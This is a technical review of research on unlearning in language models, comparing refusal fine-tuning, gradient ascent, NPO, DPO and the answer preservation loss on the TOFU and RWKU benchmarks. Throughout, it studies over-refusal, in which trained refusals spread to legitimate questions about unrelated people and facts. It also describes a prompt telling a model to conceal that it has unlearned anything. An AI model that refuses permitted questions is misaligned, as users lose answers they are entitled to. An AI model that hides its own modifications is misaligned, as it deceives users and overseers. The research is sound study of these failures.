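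Another way to change less of the model is to train only a few of its layers. The team tried this with refusal fine-tuning and the three other methods, updating four adjacent layers of Llama 3 at a time. They report that training the early layers improved forgetting without affecting neighbor knowledge. One of their explanations is that changes in early layers may distort the meaning of words tied to the target, such as a name. That would help refusal training, which needs to attach the refusal to one name and not to questions in general. But they discuss the methods together and give no separate figures for refusals.

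Refusal fine-tuning had almost no effect on Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Its score went from 47.4 to 46.6 on forget questions and from 61.4 to 61.5 on neighbor questions. The neighbor score held steady because the model hadn't learned to refuse questions about the target either. Gradient ascent did work on this model, lowering its forget score to 14.3. The team chose a learning rate for each method by trying a range of values, and the one for refusals may have been too low for this model. Low damage to neighbors is therefore hard to interpret without the forget score.

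### An instruction can spread too

The team also tried to make the models forget without any training. They instructed the model in the prompt to answer as if it had never known the person, and not to reveal that it had unlearned anything. Llama 3's score on forget questions fell to 1.9, lower than with any of the training methods. Its score on neighbor questions fell to 46.5, almost the same as after refusal fine-tuning.

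The overfitting argument of Maini and colleagues cannot apply here, because the weights did not change. When Llama 3 was told to forget one person, it also stopped giving correct answers about other subjects. Told to forget Mark Cuban, for example, it said it wasn't familiar with what Yahoo! had paid for Broadcast.com. Part of the spread may come from how broadly a model already interprets a request to know nothing about someone. Refusal training could build on the same tendency, although similar scores alone don't show that the spread has the same cause in both cases.

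The instruction also lowered the score on neighbor blanks more than refusal fine-tuning did, from 95.6 to 65.0 rather than to 86.9. This fits the explanation based on format, because the instruction covers everything about the person without specifying a kind of question. But some of the loss came from wrong answers. When asked to fill in Broadcast.com's former name, Llama 3 said it wasn't sure and guessed "Broadcast.com".

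Phi-3 changed much less. Its score on forget questions fell from 47.4 to 34.6, and its score on neighbor questions fell from 61.4 to 56.1. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how well each one follows instructions.

### General knowledge

In TOFU, refusal training on ten authors eliminated correct answers about world facts. Llama 3 showed no such collapse in RWKU. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, rose from 53.5 to 59.3 after refusal fine-tuning of all weights, and to 58.2 with LoRA. These scores make it very unlikely that the model had learned to refuse questions of every kind.

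Shorter answers could have raised the TriviaQA score and hidden a modest number of refusals. The increase probably doesn't reflect added knowledge. The score here is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply and the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference. Extra words lower it. The published replies suggest that refusal training made Llama 3 terser. When filling in Mark Cuban's birthplace, the original model repeated the whole sentence, while the refusal model wrote only "Pittsburgh". Both replies are correct, but F1 would be 0.17 for the eleven-word sentence and 1 for the single word.

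The test prompt also makes refusals less likely because it starts with several trivia questions and their answers, which encourage the model to answer the next one. The prompts for neighbor questions have no examples. The other general tests are even less useful for measuring refusals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the score fell only from 65.7 to 65.4, but the testers compared the probabilities of the listed options, so the model could not refuse.

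One result does point to a wider side effect. Jin and colleagues gave the models open-ended instructions and measured how varied the word sequences in their replies were. In the Llama 3 experiment, refusal fine-tuning that updated all the weights lowered this score from 705.8 to 588.1, the largest drop of any method. They suggest that training on simple refusals may have harmed the model's ability to generate text. Short answers, repeated phrases and outright refusals could all lower the score, so the drop alone doesn't show which was responsible.

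### Forgetting up to 50 people at once

Jin and colleagues then made Llama 3 forget 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 people at once. Gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people, and neither NPO nor DPO could make it forget the targets while preserving other knowledge. The team found refusal fine-tuning more stable and reported no significant harm to neighbor knowledge. They suggest it is more stable because it is a form of instruction tuning, the ordinary supervised training that teaches a model how to respond to requests.

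This seems to conflict with the single-person experiment, in which scores on neighbor questions fell by nearly half. The training settings may explain some of the difference. For the larger groups, the team went through the data twice instead of three times and chose lower learning rates to keep the models from collapsing. This weaker training could have limited how far refusals spread, so the results don't show that forgetting 50 people does less harm to knowledge about their neighbors than forgetting one.

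In TOFU, raising the number of authors to forget from two to ten destroyed the model's other knowledge. RWKU's results show that a larger forget set doesn't always do this, even without the retain loss that TOFU's runs included. The two benchmarks used different models, training settings and kinds of people, so the comparison can't identify what protected Llama 3. But it suggests that how hard a developer trains a model to refuse can matter more than whether the training includes answers the model should keep.

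## Late 2024: a loss that penalizes refusals on retained questions

In TOFU's ten-author run, refusal training wiped out nearly all correct answers, even though the developer also trained the model on one retained question, with its true answer, for every forget question. In October 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed that this happens because ordinary retain losses raise the probability of the true answer but have no term that lowers the probability of "I don't know". Their *answer preservation (AP) loss* does both, and with it the model went back to answering most retained questions. They presented the work in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference.

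### Why protecting the answer left room for refusals

The explanation starts from a difference between gradient ascent and refusal training. Gradient ascent makes the true answers to forget questions less likely. Retained questions resemble forget questions, so their true answers become less likely too. An ordinary retain loss directly counters this by making those answers more likely again.

Refusal training makes "I don't know" more likely on forget questions and has much less effect on the true answers. The refusal also becomes more likely on retained questions, because they resemble the forget questions. The true answer to a retained question may still be about as probable as before, so a loss that measures only the true answer does little to correct the refusals.

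Yuan and colleagues support this with curves from the ten-author run, in which ROUGE fell at nearly the same rate on the retained authors as on the forgotten ones. The clearest numbers come from their later test on real people. After refusal training with an ordinary retain loss, the average answer probability fell from 0.390 to 0.374 for the forgotten people and rose slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355, for their neighbors, but ROUGE fell below 0.002 for both groups. In TOFU, the true answers did lose some probability. After the ten-author run, it was 0.596 on the forget set and 0.740 on retained authors. After the two-author run, it was still 0.94 on retained authors.

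An ordinary retain loss does lower the probability of refusals, though only indirectly, because the probabilities of all complete replies to a question add up to 1. If the true answer has a probability of 0.9, all refusals together can have at most 0.1. The same constraint applies at every token, so raising the probability that a reply opens with "Jordan" lowers the probability that it opens with "I'm".

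We can estimate how strong this indirect push is. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that every refusal opens with "I'm" and has five tokens, and that true answers have twenty. With losses averaged per token, as in TOFU, the two losses move the score of "I'm" with these strengths:

- The refusal loss, on a forget question, raises it by (1 − p("I'm")) / 5.
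- The ordinary retain loss, on a retained question, lowers it by p("I'm") / 20.

| Stage of training | p("I'm"), forget question | p("I'm"), retained question | Push up from refusal loss | Push down from retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.0005 |
| After refusals have spread | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.045 |

At the start, the push toward refusing is about 400 times stronger than the push against it. The retain loss becomes stronger only after the model has begun to refuse retained questions. If each push carried over fully from one question to the next, the model would first refuse almost everything and then slowly recover, which is the zig-zag that Maini and colleagues saw in TOFU. In real training, pushes carry over only in part and refusals begin in many different ways. But the estimate suggests that ordinary retain losses oppose refusals, though too weakly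 at first to prevent them.

The models that Zare Zade and colleagues trained with the retain loss that keeps output probabilities close to the original ones also collapsed at ten authors. The same reading may explain this collapse. The loss acts on "I'm" as well as on the true answer, but it makes almost no correction while "I'm" is still unlikely.

### How the AP loss works

For each retained question, the training program picks one of the 100 refusals at random and compares it with the true answer:

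L(AP) = −(1/β) log σ( −β log[ p(refusal) / p(answer) ] )

Here p is the probability of a whole reply, which is the product of its token probabilities, and σ is the same function as in DPO. The formula simplifies to

L(AP) = (1/β) log( 1 + [ p(refusal) / p(answer) ]^β )

The loss therefore shrinks when the true answer becomes more likely or the refusal less likely. It looks like DPO with the roles of answer and refusal swapped, except that it doesn't use the model before unlearning as a reference. Yuan and colleagues add it, with equal weight, to the usual refusal loss on the forget set.

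The gradient gives the direction and strength of each training step:

∇L(AP) = W × ∇( log p(refusal) − log p(answer) )

W = 1 / ( 1 + [ p(answer) / p(refusal) ]^β )

Training moves against the gradient, so each step makes the refusal less likely and the true answer more likely. W sets the strength of this effect, based on how likely the two replies are relative to each other. With β = 1, if the true answer is 1,000 times as likely as the refusal, W = 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the loss barely changes the model. If the two are equally likely, W is 0.5. If the refusal is ten times as likely as the answer, W = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Yuan and colleagues describe W as a weight that starts near zero and grows when refusals begin to spread.

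Their experiments used β = 0.1, however, and that makes W much flatter.

| Answer : refusal | W with β = 1 | W with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 : 1 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 : 10 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

With β = 0.1, the AP loss pushes down the refusal's probability well before the model is likely to refuse. Even when the answer is ten billion times as likely as the refusal, W is still 0.09. This early effect may matter more than the adaptive weighting. At the first token of the reply, the AP loss lowers the score of "I'm" with strength W, however unlikely "I'm" already is. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, that strength is 0.33, compared with 0.0005 for the ordinary retain loss at the start of training in the estimate above. Yuan and colleagues didn't report AP results for other values of β, so the importance of the early effect is only inferred from the formula.

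Reply length also affects W, because a reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as tokens are added. Suppose a model opens with the true answer with probability 0.9 and with a refusal with probability 0.1. If the answer has 24 more tokens at 0.85 each and the refusal has four more at 0.9 each, their total probabilities are 0.018 and 0.066. A model that always picks the most likely next token would start on the true answer, but the loss uses the total probabilities, and the refusal's is more than three times the answer's. With β = 1, W would be 0.78, far higher than for a short answer with the same per-token probabilities. With β = 0.1 it is 0.53, so a small β also keeps W similar for long and short answers.

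The number of refusals on the list has the opposite effect. Suppose the model refuses a question 99% of the time and spreads those refusals evenly over the 100 versions, so each version has a probability of about 0.01. If the true answer also has a probability of about 0.01, it ties with any single refusal and W is 0.5, even though the refusals together are 99 times as likely as the answer.

### Fictitious authors with and without the penalty

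Yuan and colleagues ran refusal training on TOFU with each retain loss, keeping the model, learning rate and number of passes the same. The table gives ROUGE-L recall for each set of questions, followed by model utility.

| Authors forgotten | Retain loss | Forget set | Retained fictitious authors | Real authors | World facts | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.010 | 0.473 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.671 |
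| 2 | AP | 0.013 | 0.876 | 0.926 | 0.875 | 0.758 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | AP | 0.031 | 0.757 | 0.897 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| 20 | Ordinary | 0.011 | 0.142 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 20 | AP | 0.043 | 0.714 | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.747 |

The AP models still gave almost none of the forgotten answers, but they answered most of the other questions. The improvement extended far beyond the questions used in training. AP training draws on the same pool of retained questions as ordinary training, and when ten authors are being forgotten, only about 23% of that pool should be drawn. Even if the model scored 1 on every question drawn, it would need to average about 0.68 on the rest to reach the overall 0.757. Questions about real authors and world facts never appear in training, and scores on them hardly fell. Learning not to refuse evidently spreads to similar questions,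 much as learning to refuse does.

With AP, the retained fictitious authors, who are closest to the forgotten ones, again lose the most as the forget set grows, while real authors and world facts stay near their original level. This decline barely shows in model utility, which stays close to the 0.758 that Zare Zade and colleagues measured before unlearning. That is partly because model utility is a harmonic mean, which depends most on its lowest components, and some of those rose. For example, the relative probability of the correct answers about real authors rose from 0.492 in the two-author run to 0.575 in the twenty-author run.

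The remaining errors don't seem to be mainly refusals. AP makes the model answer again, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Yuan and colleagues also scored how similar in meaning each reply was to the model's reply before unlearning, with 1 for an identical reply. A model that refused nearly every retained question averaged 0.05, and the AP model that had forgotten twenty authors averaged 0.89. If a refusal scores about 0.05, refusals can make up at most 12% of the AP model's replies, because a larger share would pull the average below 0.89 even if every other reply had stayed the same. Yet 37% of its replies failed the entailment test, up from 8% in the two-author run. At least a quarter of its replies therefore failed this strict test without being refusals, probably because they changed or added a detail.

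Replacing DPO's retain loss with AP tests the diagnosis. With a retain loss on ordinary answers, DPO's utility was 0.756 after forgetting two authors and zero after ten or twenty. With AP, it was 0.759, 0.717 and 0.699. Since only the retain loss changed, the collapse did not come from the forget loss alone. But the DPO models also forgot less with AP. At ten authors, their *forget efficacy*, which is 1 minus the average of several measures of remaining knowledge on the forget set, fell from 0.824 to 0.546. With refusal fine-tuning, it fell only from 0.795 to 0.748.

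Training with LoRA gave a similar result. With the ordinary loss on retained answers, LoRA kept utility at 0.749 at ten authors, but forget efficacy was only 0.263, so the model had hardly learned to refuse anything. LoRA's apparent protection of other knowledge here, as in some of the RWKU results, came from weak forgetting. AP reached almost the same utility, 0.747, with a forget efficacy of 0.743, so it let the model refuse questions about the targets without refusing questions about everyone else. The team tuned the learning rate for each method, which makes it less likely that the ordinary loss failed because of one bad setting.

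Two later reruns support the benefit of AP. Zare Zade and colleagues obtained utilities of 0.757, 0.752 and 0.742 at the three sizes, almost the same as the original figures, but their set-up was also nearly the same. In *SEPS*, Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) ran the same comparison with a different utility score that includes ratings by another language model.

| Authors forgotten | Utility, ordinary retain loss | Utility, AP |
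|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.681 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.660 |
| 20 | 0.505 | 0.613 |

AP does best at every size here too, but the ordinary retain loss no longer fails at twenty authors. The different score accounts for some of the gap from Yuan's 0.058. Training time may account for more, because Jeung and colleagues plotted ten passes of unlearning instead of the original five, and the extra passes would give a model more time to recover after its low point. Every rerun shows a collapse at ten authors, but the result at twenty seems to depend on the details of training.

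AP does not erase the facts a model is meant to forget. After the model learned to refuse questions about twenty authors, it still gave the tokens of their true answers an average probability of 0.70. Zare Zade and colleagues combined AP with their attention-blurring method. This raised their version of the forget efficacy score at twenty authors from 0.613 to about 0.87, while utility stayed at 0.756. The combination can therefore remove more of the knowledge while keeping both the refusals and the protection for retained answers.

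### When the requests keep coming

A company that honors the right to be forgotten would receive requests over months or years. Yuan and colleagues simulated this with TOFU by making a model forget one group of authors after another, without resetting it between requests. In one sequence, the model forgot 2 of the 200 authors at a time, ten times. In another, it forgot 10 at a time until it had forgotten half. In the hardest, it forgot 20 at a time, nine times, which left only 20.

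AP kept utility high throughout the sequence of two-author requests. More surprisingly, refusal training with the ordinary retain loss avoided the near-zero scores that every other older method reached at some point. By the end, the model had forgotten twenty authors, and forgetting that many at once had brought utility down to 0.058. Small requests may limit the damage because each short run ends before refusals have spread far.

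In both longer sequences, the utility of the AP models declined over the last few requests, ending near zero in the hardest one. Scores fell for real authors and world facts, while ROUGE and entailment on the retained fictitious authors remained stable.

The stable scores are less impressive than they look, because by the last request the test on retained authors mostly covers questions the model has just trained on. That request has 400 forget questions, with 400 retained questions left to draw from. Under TOFU's sampling, five passes make 2,000 draws, so the average retained question is drawn five times and over 99% are drawn at least once. The other two sets test the model on questions that weren't part of this training.

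Yuan and colleagues suggest that a small retain set makes it too easy for the true answers to become far more likely than the refusals. W then becomes small, and the AP loss stops pushing down the probability of refusals on any question. With β = 0.1, W drops to 0.1 only when the answer is about 3.5 billion times as likely as the refusal. Such a ratio is possible, since the loss can lower the probability of every token in a refusal, but the team did not report the ratios. Another possible explanation is that the model learns a narrower rule. After nine requests, it has been trained to refuse questions about 180 authors and answer questions about 20, so "answer only about these 20" fits all of those examples.

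The remedy they tried fits both explanations. They topped up the retain set with random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses unrelated to TOFU, so that it always held 2,000 examples. In the sequence of twenty-author requests, the retain set needs 400 Alpaca examples at the sixth request, when TOFU's own pool falls to 1,600, and 1,600 when only 400 TOFU examples remain. The extra data largely prevented the late fall in utility. It made the retain set both larger and more varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Separating them would require adding the same number of examples about more fictitious authors instead. The result is useful to developers either way, because general instruction data is easy to get and using it doesn't require knowing what the next person will ask to remove.

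### Twenty real people

TOFU draws its test questions about retained authors from the same pool as the training questions. For a stricter test, Yuan and colleagues used real people of whom the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had detailed knowledge, such as the Italian film director Dario Argento, with 20 questions about each. They chose 20 people to forget and 40 others as neighbors. The retain loss used 20 of the neighbors, and the other 20 appeared only in the test. To do well on these held-out neighbors, a model had to apply what it had learned about which people to answer questions about to people left out of the unlearning training.

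The table compares results on the held-out neighbors before unlearning and after refusal training with each retain loss. As before, "Similarity" compares the model's replies with its earlier ones.

| Measure on held-out neighbors | Before unlearning | Ordinary retain loss | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.780 | 0.002 | 0.708 |
| Answer probability | 0.338 | 0.355 | 0.300 |
| Entailment | 0.628 | 0.000 | 0.438 |
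| Similarity | 0.982 | 0.035 | 0.800 |
| Model utility | 0.6145 | 0.0000 | 0.5311 |

DPO models trained with ordinary retained answers also had zero utility. The AP model kept 86% of the original utility and forgot its targets about as thoroughly as the ordinary refusal model (forget efficacy of 0.824 versus 0.821). The benefit of AP is thus not limited to invented authors or to people in the training data.

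The utility of 0.0000 comes from an entailment score of zero, since a zero in any component makes the utility zero. A model that answered every question about the neighbors wrongly would also score zero on both, so the utility alone doesn't show that the model refused them all. The evidence for refusals comes from the other measures. ROUGE near zero makes ordinary answers unlikely, and the replies contained almost no repeated words, which rules out the looping gibberish that gradient ascent produces. Yuan and colleagues describe the replies as mainly refusals but give no refusal rate.

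Some of the refusals may not have been over-abstention. Even before unlearning, 37% of Llama 3's replies about these neighbors failed the entailment test. The test may have missed some correct answers, but the model probably couldn't answer all of the questions even then. Declining to answer the ones it couldn't would be better than guessing.

The AP model's utility score also overstates its performance. Its entailment score fell from 0.628 to 0.438, so it lost about 30% of the replies that had supported the right answer. For real people, a reply passes the entailment test whenever the correct answer follows from it, so extra details can't explain this drop as they might in TOFU. Refusals could make up at most about a fifth of all replies, by the same calculation as for the fictitious authors.

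Some of the lost utility may not come from refusals. When Yuan and colleagues trained with LoRA on the ordinary retain loss alone, utility on the held-out neighbors fell from 0.6145 to 0.4820. Brief training on answers about 20 people can evidently worsen a model's answers about others. Refusal training plus AP, also with LoRA, scored higher than that control, at 0.5349.

### General trivia and the format of the test

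The team also tested general knowledge. On TriviaQA, the score fell from 0.5108 to 0.2477 with the ordinary retain loss and to 0.3360 with AP, so AP prevented only about a third of the drop. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the score fell from 0.6384 to 0.6248 with the ordinary loss and to 0.6204 with AP.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA scores fell because its short questions and answers look like those in the forget set. That would fit the RWKU results, where refusals seemed to depend on the question format. As in the RWKU tests, MMLU's format doesn't let the model refuse. Training on neighbors helped less with trivia than with questions about other people, presumably because the retain set contained only questions about people. Adding Alpaca examples might help here, as it did in the long sequences, but the team did not try it in this experiment.

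With LoRA and the ordinary retain loss, utility on the neighbors was still zero, but TriviaQA fell only to 0.4628. With LoRA and AP, TriviaQA was 0.4706. The model trained with the ordinary retain loss had learned to refuse questions about people in general while still answering most trivia, so the refusals did not have to cause the loss of general knowledge seen under full training. AP with LoRA was the paper's best combination of refusal training for protecting both the neighbors and general knowledge.

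AP lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 0.361 to 0.271, compared with 0.324 for the ordinary retain loss. The penalty on refusals could have caused this, because the right response to some of the test's questions is to decline to comment. But the drop disappeared with LoRA, where the AP model scored 0.362, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. None of these tests measured how the AP models handle reworded or combined questions, which later researchers examined.

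### Why RWKU's batch result was milder

Jin and colleagues had reported that refusal training on up to 50 people at once did no significant harm to neighbor knowledge. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the same version of Llama 3 learned to refuse questions about 20 people and then refused almost every question about their neighbors. The contrast is especially odd because Jin and colleagues' RWKU runs had no retain loss.

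The choice of metric explains very little of the difference between RWKU's result and Yuan's. Yuan's zero comes from a harmonic mean, which can exaggerate a failure, but ROUGE on Yuan's neighbors was only 0.002, so the model would also have failed by ROUGE, the measure RWKU reports. RWKU's neighbor tests also include fill-in-the-blank sentences, which refusal training disturbs much less than questions, and these could raise an overall score.

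The choice of neighbors probably matters more. In Yuan's test the neighbors are other well-known people, and a question about one of them can differ from a forget question only in the name. Many of RWKU's neighbors are films or companies, so a model that has learned to refuse questions about famous people might still say who directed *The Shawshank Redemption*. The LoRA results support this, since the LoRA model refused questions about people but kept answering trivia. The long, detailed questions in RWKU's refusal data could also help a model tell the target apart from everyone else.

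Training strength is the other likely reason, since Jin and colleagues trained more gently on batches than on single people. For the older methods, Yuan and colleagues tried three and five passes at learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.00001 and reported the best result. Their zero therefore didn't come from a single bad setting, but training more gently than any of these settings might have spared the neighbors. RWKU's neighbors were harmed in the single-person runs, where the training was stronger.

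*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which proposes another unlearning method, found that some of RWKU's published training settings did not work well when a model was made to forget ten of the benchmark's people together, in runs of five and ten passes. The finding covers several methods and isn't specific to refusals, but it is another reason to be careful with RWKU's settings, because batch results can depend heavily on tuning.

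The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed. A direct comparison would train the same model twice, once with each experiment's settings, until both versions refused questions about the same people equally often, and then ask each version about both kinds of neighbor. Until someone does that, RWKU's milder result is weak evidence that a developer can safely leave out the retain loss, particularly if users will ask about people who resemble the ones the model was trained to forget.

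## 2025: do refusals follow the wording or the person?

Experiments up to late 2024 gave conflicting results on how far refusals spread, partly because TOFU and RWKU tested different kinds of neighbors. A developer choosing which retained questions to train on needs to know which kind of closeness to the forgotten material puts a question at risk of being refused.

Suppose a model learns to refuse questions about the novelist J. K. Rowling, including "When was J. K. Rowling born?" Researchers have explained in three ways which other answers get worse, and each explanation predicts a worse answer to a different question that the model should still answer.

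| Explanation | Retained question most at risk | Connection to the forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | When was Nelson Mandela born? | Same form, unrelated person |
| Link to the forgotten person | What was Emma Watson's first lead role? | Watson starred in the films of Rowling's books |
| Shared domain | On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot? | Twain was also a writer |

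If wording matters most, the model should refuse the Mandela question and still answer the other two. If links matter most, it should refuse questions about Watson however the user phrases them. If domain matters most, it should do the same for Twain. TOFU cannot separate these explanations, because its retained authors have the same profession and the same list of questions as the forgotten ones. In RWKU, refusals affected direct questions far more than incomplete sentences, which suggests that the form of the prompt plays some part.

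### Neighbors sorted by edit similarity

In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee built a separate neighbor set for each explanation. The questions in the table above are their examples. They released the paper in February 2025, and it later appeared in the Findings of ACL, a publication of the main computational linguistics conference.

To compare wording without the influence of names, they had GPT-4o replace people, dates, organizations, titles and awards with a placeholder. The Rowling and Mandela questions both become "When was {X} born?" They then counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one question into the other, and converted this edit distance into a score:

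similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer question

Two questions count as similar if their similarity score is 0.75 or above and as different if it is 0.4 or below. If edits are counted by character, "When was {X} born?" and "Where was {X} born?" score 0.89 even though they ask for different facts, because they are two edits apart and the longer one has 19 characters. "What is {X}'s date of birth?" asks for the same fact as the first question, but it is ten characters longer, so the two can't score above 0.64.

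The main experiment made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 forget ten prominent people, including actors, singers, politicians and business leaders, using 150 questions. The three neighbor sets were:

- 182 questions about linked people, whose Wikipedia pages link to the forgotten person's page and back
- 150 questions about people in the same profession
- 212 questions with similar wording, made by putting unrelated names into forms that recurred in the forget set

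Every question about linked people or people in the same profession had to differ in wording from the forget set. Like the RWKU team, Chang and Lee kept only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning.

### The damage to each set

The team trained the model with refusal fine-tuning, DPO, gradient ascent and NPO, at first without any retain loss. Only refusal fine-tuning and this version of DPO teach refusals. Utility was the arithmetic mean of ROUGE, answer probability, entailment and similarity to the model's earlier reply. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows what share of its original utility the model lost on each set.

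| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |

Questions with similar wording lost the most under every method. Chang and Lee conclude that wording matters more than a shared profession or a link between people. With refusal fine-tuning, though, refusals spread to all three sets, and the extra loss on similarly worded questions was only 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for gradient ascent.

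The refusal results may understate the effect of wording because the scores had little room to fall. In Yuan and colleagues' test on real people, the model that refused nearly every question about neighbors would still average about 0.10 on these four measures, almost all from answer probability. Chang and Lee's refusal model scored between 0.17 and 0.20 on its neighbor sets, not far above that average.

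Their DPO runs with a lower learning rate support this reading. In these runs, the model lost 55% of its utility on linked people, 52% on people in the same profession and 70% on similarly worded questions. The loss on similarly worded questions was 15 to 18 points larger than the other two, a much wider gap than in the main run. But DPO also makes the true answer less likely, so these runs don't establish how large the gap would be under plain refusal training.

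The higher losses for refusal methods don't prove that these methods are more harmful than gradient ascent at the same level of forgetting. Chang and Lee tuned every method to a forget efficacy between 0.65 and 0.75, a score that includes answer probability. Refusal training barely lowers this probability, so a refusal model has to lose more on the other measures to reach the same score.

The explanations can also be true at the same time. In the team's charts, the worst losses were on questions that shared wording with the forget set and also had either a link or a profession in common with it.

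### A different result on fictitious authors

Chang and Lee repeated the test on TOFU with Llama 2, which had to forget two authors. They compared 34 similarly worded questions with 34 differently worded ones. Both sets are about fictitious authors the model should remember, so the domain is the same. If the wording explanation is right, the similarly worded set should show more damage.

The paper's text reports that result, but the scores in its appendix mostly show the opposite. Refusal fine-tuning removed 64% of utility on similarly worded questions and 71% on differently worded ones. DPO removed 42% and 55%, gradient ascent removed 35% and 42%, and NPO removed 61% from both. Each set has only 34 questions, so a few unusual ones could change which set lost more, but as published the scores don't support the wording explanation, which therefore depends on the experiment with real people.

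### Wording or the kind of fact

A retained question about Mandela's date of birth resembles the Rowling question in both its wording and the kind of fact it asks for. The model might therefore have learned to refuse requests for birth dates, regardless of wording.

A test with reworded questions gives some support to this alternative. Chang and Lee had GPT-4o write three new versions of each question and kept the questions that the original model could still answer. Refusal fine-tuning removed 78% of utility on the reworded versions of similar questions and 76% on those of different questions. DPO removed 83% and 79%, and gradient ascent removed 56% and 49%.

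Some of the gap therefore remained after the rewording. Chang and Lee conclude that the damage extends beyond surface wording to related meanings. The same result would appear if the model tended to refuse questions about certain kinds of fact. Under refusal training, the gap is so small that neither explanation accounts for much of the total damage. A stronger test would vary the wording and the kind of fact independently, for example by asking for birth dates in unfamiliar wording and for other facts in familiar wording.

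The team also kept the wording similar and varied what the questions were about. The forget set contained only people, so the domain explanation predicts the largest losses on questions about other people. After refusal fine-tuning, the model lost 77% of its utility on people but 86% to 91% on companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. This counts against domain as the main cause, although if only wording mattered, the losses would be equal. The model had also scored lower on the non-human categories before unlearning, so its answers there may have been easier to disrupt. The published scores may contain errors, because gradient ascent and NPO have identical results in all four non-human categories.

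Chang and Lee offer a mechanism only for gradient ascent. As they made the model forget one set of similarly worded questions, the gradients for other questions of that form grew faster than those for differently worded questions. Questions of that form therefore produced ever larger changes to the weights. This mechanism doesn't apply directly to refusals, because gradient ascent suppresses a different answer for each question, while refusal training teaches much the same reply to all of them. With refusals, the question is the only cue for when to give that reply, so its form plausibly matters.

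### Using each neighbor set as retain data

If similarly worded questions are at risk, a developer might protect them by including them in the retain loss. Chang and Lee used each of the three neighbor sets as retain data and measured utility on all three. The table gives the results for the two methods that teach refusals, both combined with ordinary training on the retained answers.

| Method | Retain data | Linked people | Same profession | Similar wording |
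|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | None | 0.199 | 0.190 | 0.174 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | Linked people | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | Same profession | 0.166 | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | Similar wording | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.257 |
| DPO | None | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.135 |
| DPO | Linked people | 0.373 | 0.367 | 0.407 |
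| DPO | Same profession | 0.389 | 0.394 | 0.373 |
| DPO | Similar wording | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.474 |

Chang and Lee recommend using similarly worded questions as retain data. Averaged over all four methods, this choice preserved 14.7 percentage points more utility on questions with similar wording than the other choices did, and it did about as well elsewhere. It was also the best choice overall for refusal fine-tuning, but the model kept only a third of its original utility even on the questions this data protected best. On questions about linked people, the model did no better than with no retain data.

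The team also tried the retain loss that keeps the model's output probabilities near the original ones. With refusal fine-tuning and similarly worded data, utility stayed between 0.16 and 0.18 on every set, slightly lower than without a retain loss.

This fits Yuan and colleagues' view that ordinary retain losses do too little to lower the probability of refusing, a weakness that better examples can't fully make up for. Chang and Lee did not try the AP loss, so their results don't show how much the choice of examples matters once the loss penalizes refusals directly.

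DPO benefited much more from retain data, but no single set was best in every case. Data about people in the same profession protected knowledge about linked people slightly better than similarly worded questions did. Under gradient ascent, data about linked people protected knowledge about both linked people and people in the same profession better than similarly worded questions did. The team used the same three sets for training and testing, so part of each set's advantage on its own questions may come from having trained on them.

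### Direct and indirect neighbors

In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, first released in September 2025, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) made Llama 3.1 forget 20 less famous people, including the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi. They compared two sources of retain data. *Direct neighbors* are subjects linked from a person's Wikipedia page, such as Varchi's birthplace, Florence. *Indirect neighbors* are people in the same profession, such as Petrarch.

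The team trained on one kind of neighbor or a balanced mixture of both, together with general knowledge. All the methods included ordinary training on retained answers. The team then gave each model the same mixed test of retained knowledge.

| Retain data | DPO: forget efficacy / utility | Gradient difference: forget efficacy / utility | NPO: forget efficacy / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbors | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
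| Indirect neighbors | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.74 |

Before unlearning, forget efficacy was 0.30 and utility was 0.73. DPO, the only one of the three methods that teaches refusals, forgot more when trained with indirect neighbors than with direct ones, while gradient difference and NPO forgot more with direct neighbors. Utility, which reflects retained knowledge, was higher with indirect neighbors for all three methods, though only by 0.01 for DPO.

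The retain sets differed in size, which complicates the comparison. The indirect set had 1,144 questions and the direct set 364, each with another 293 general questions. Each training pass covered all the retained questions and repeated the 98 forget questions alongside them. A model would therefore train on each forget question about 15 times per pass with indirect neighbors and about 7 times with direct ones. The extra repetition could explain why DPO forgot more, but it makes the opposite result for the other methods harder to explain.

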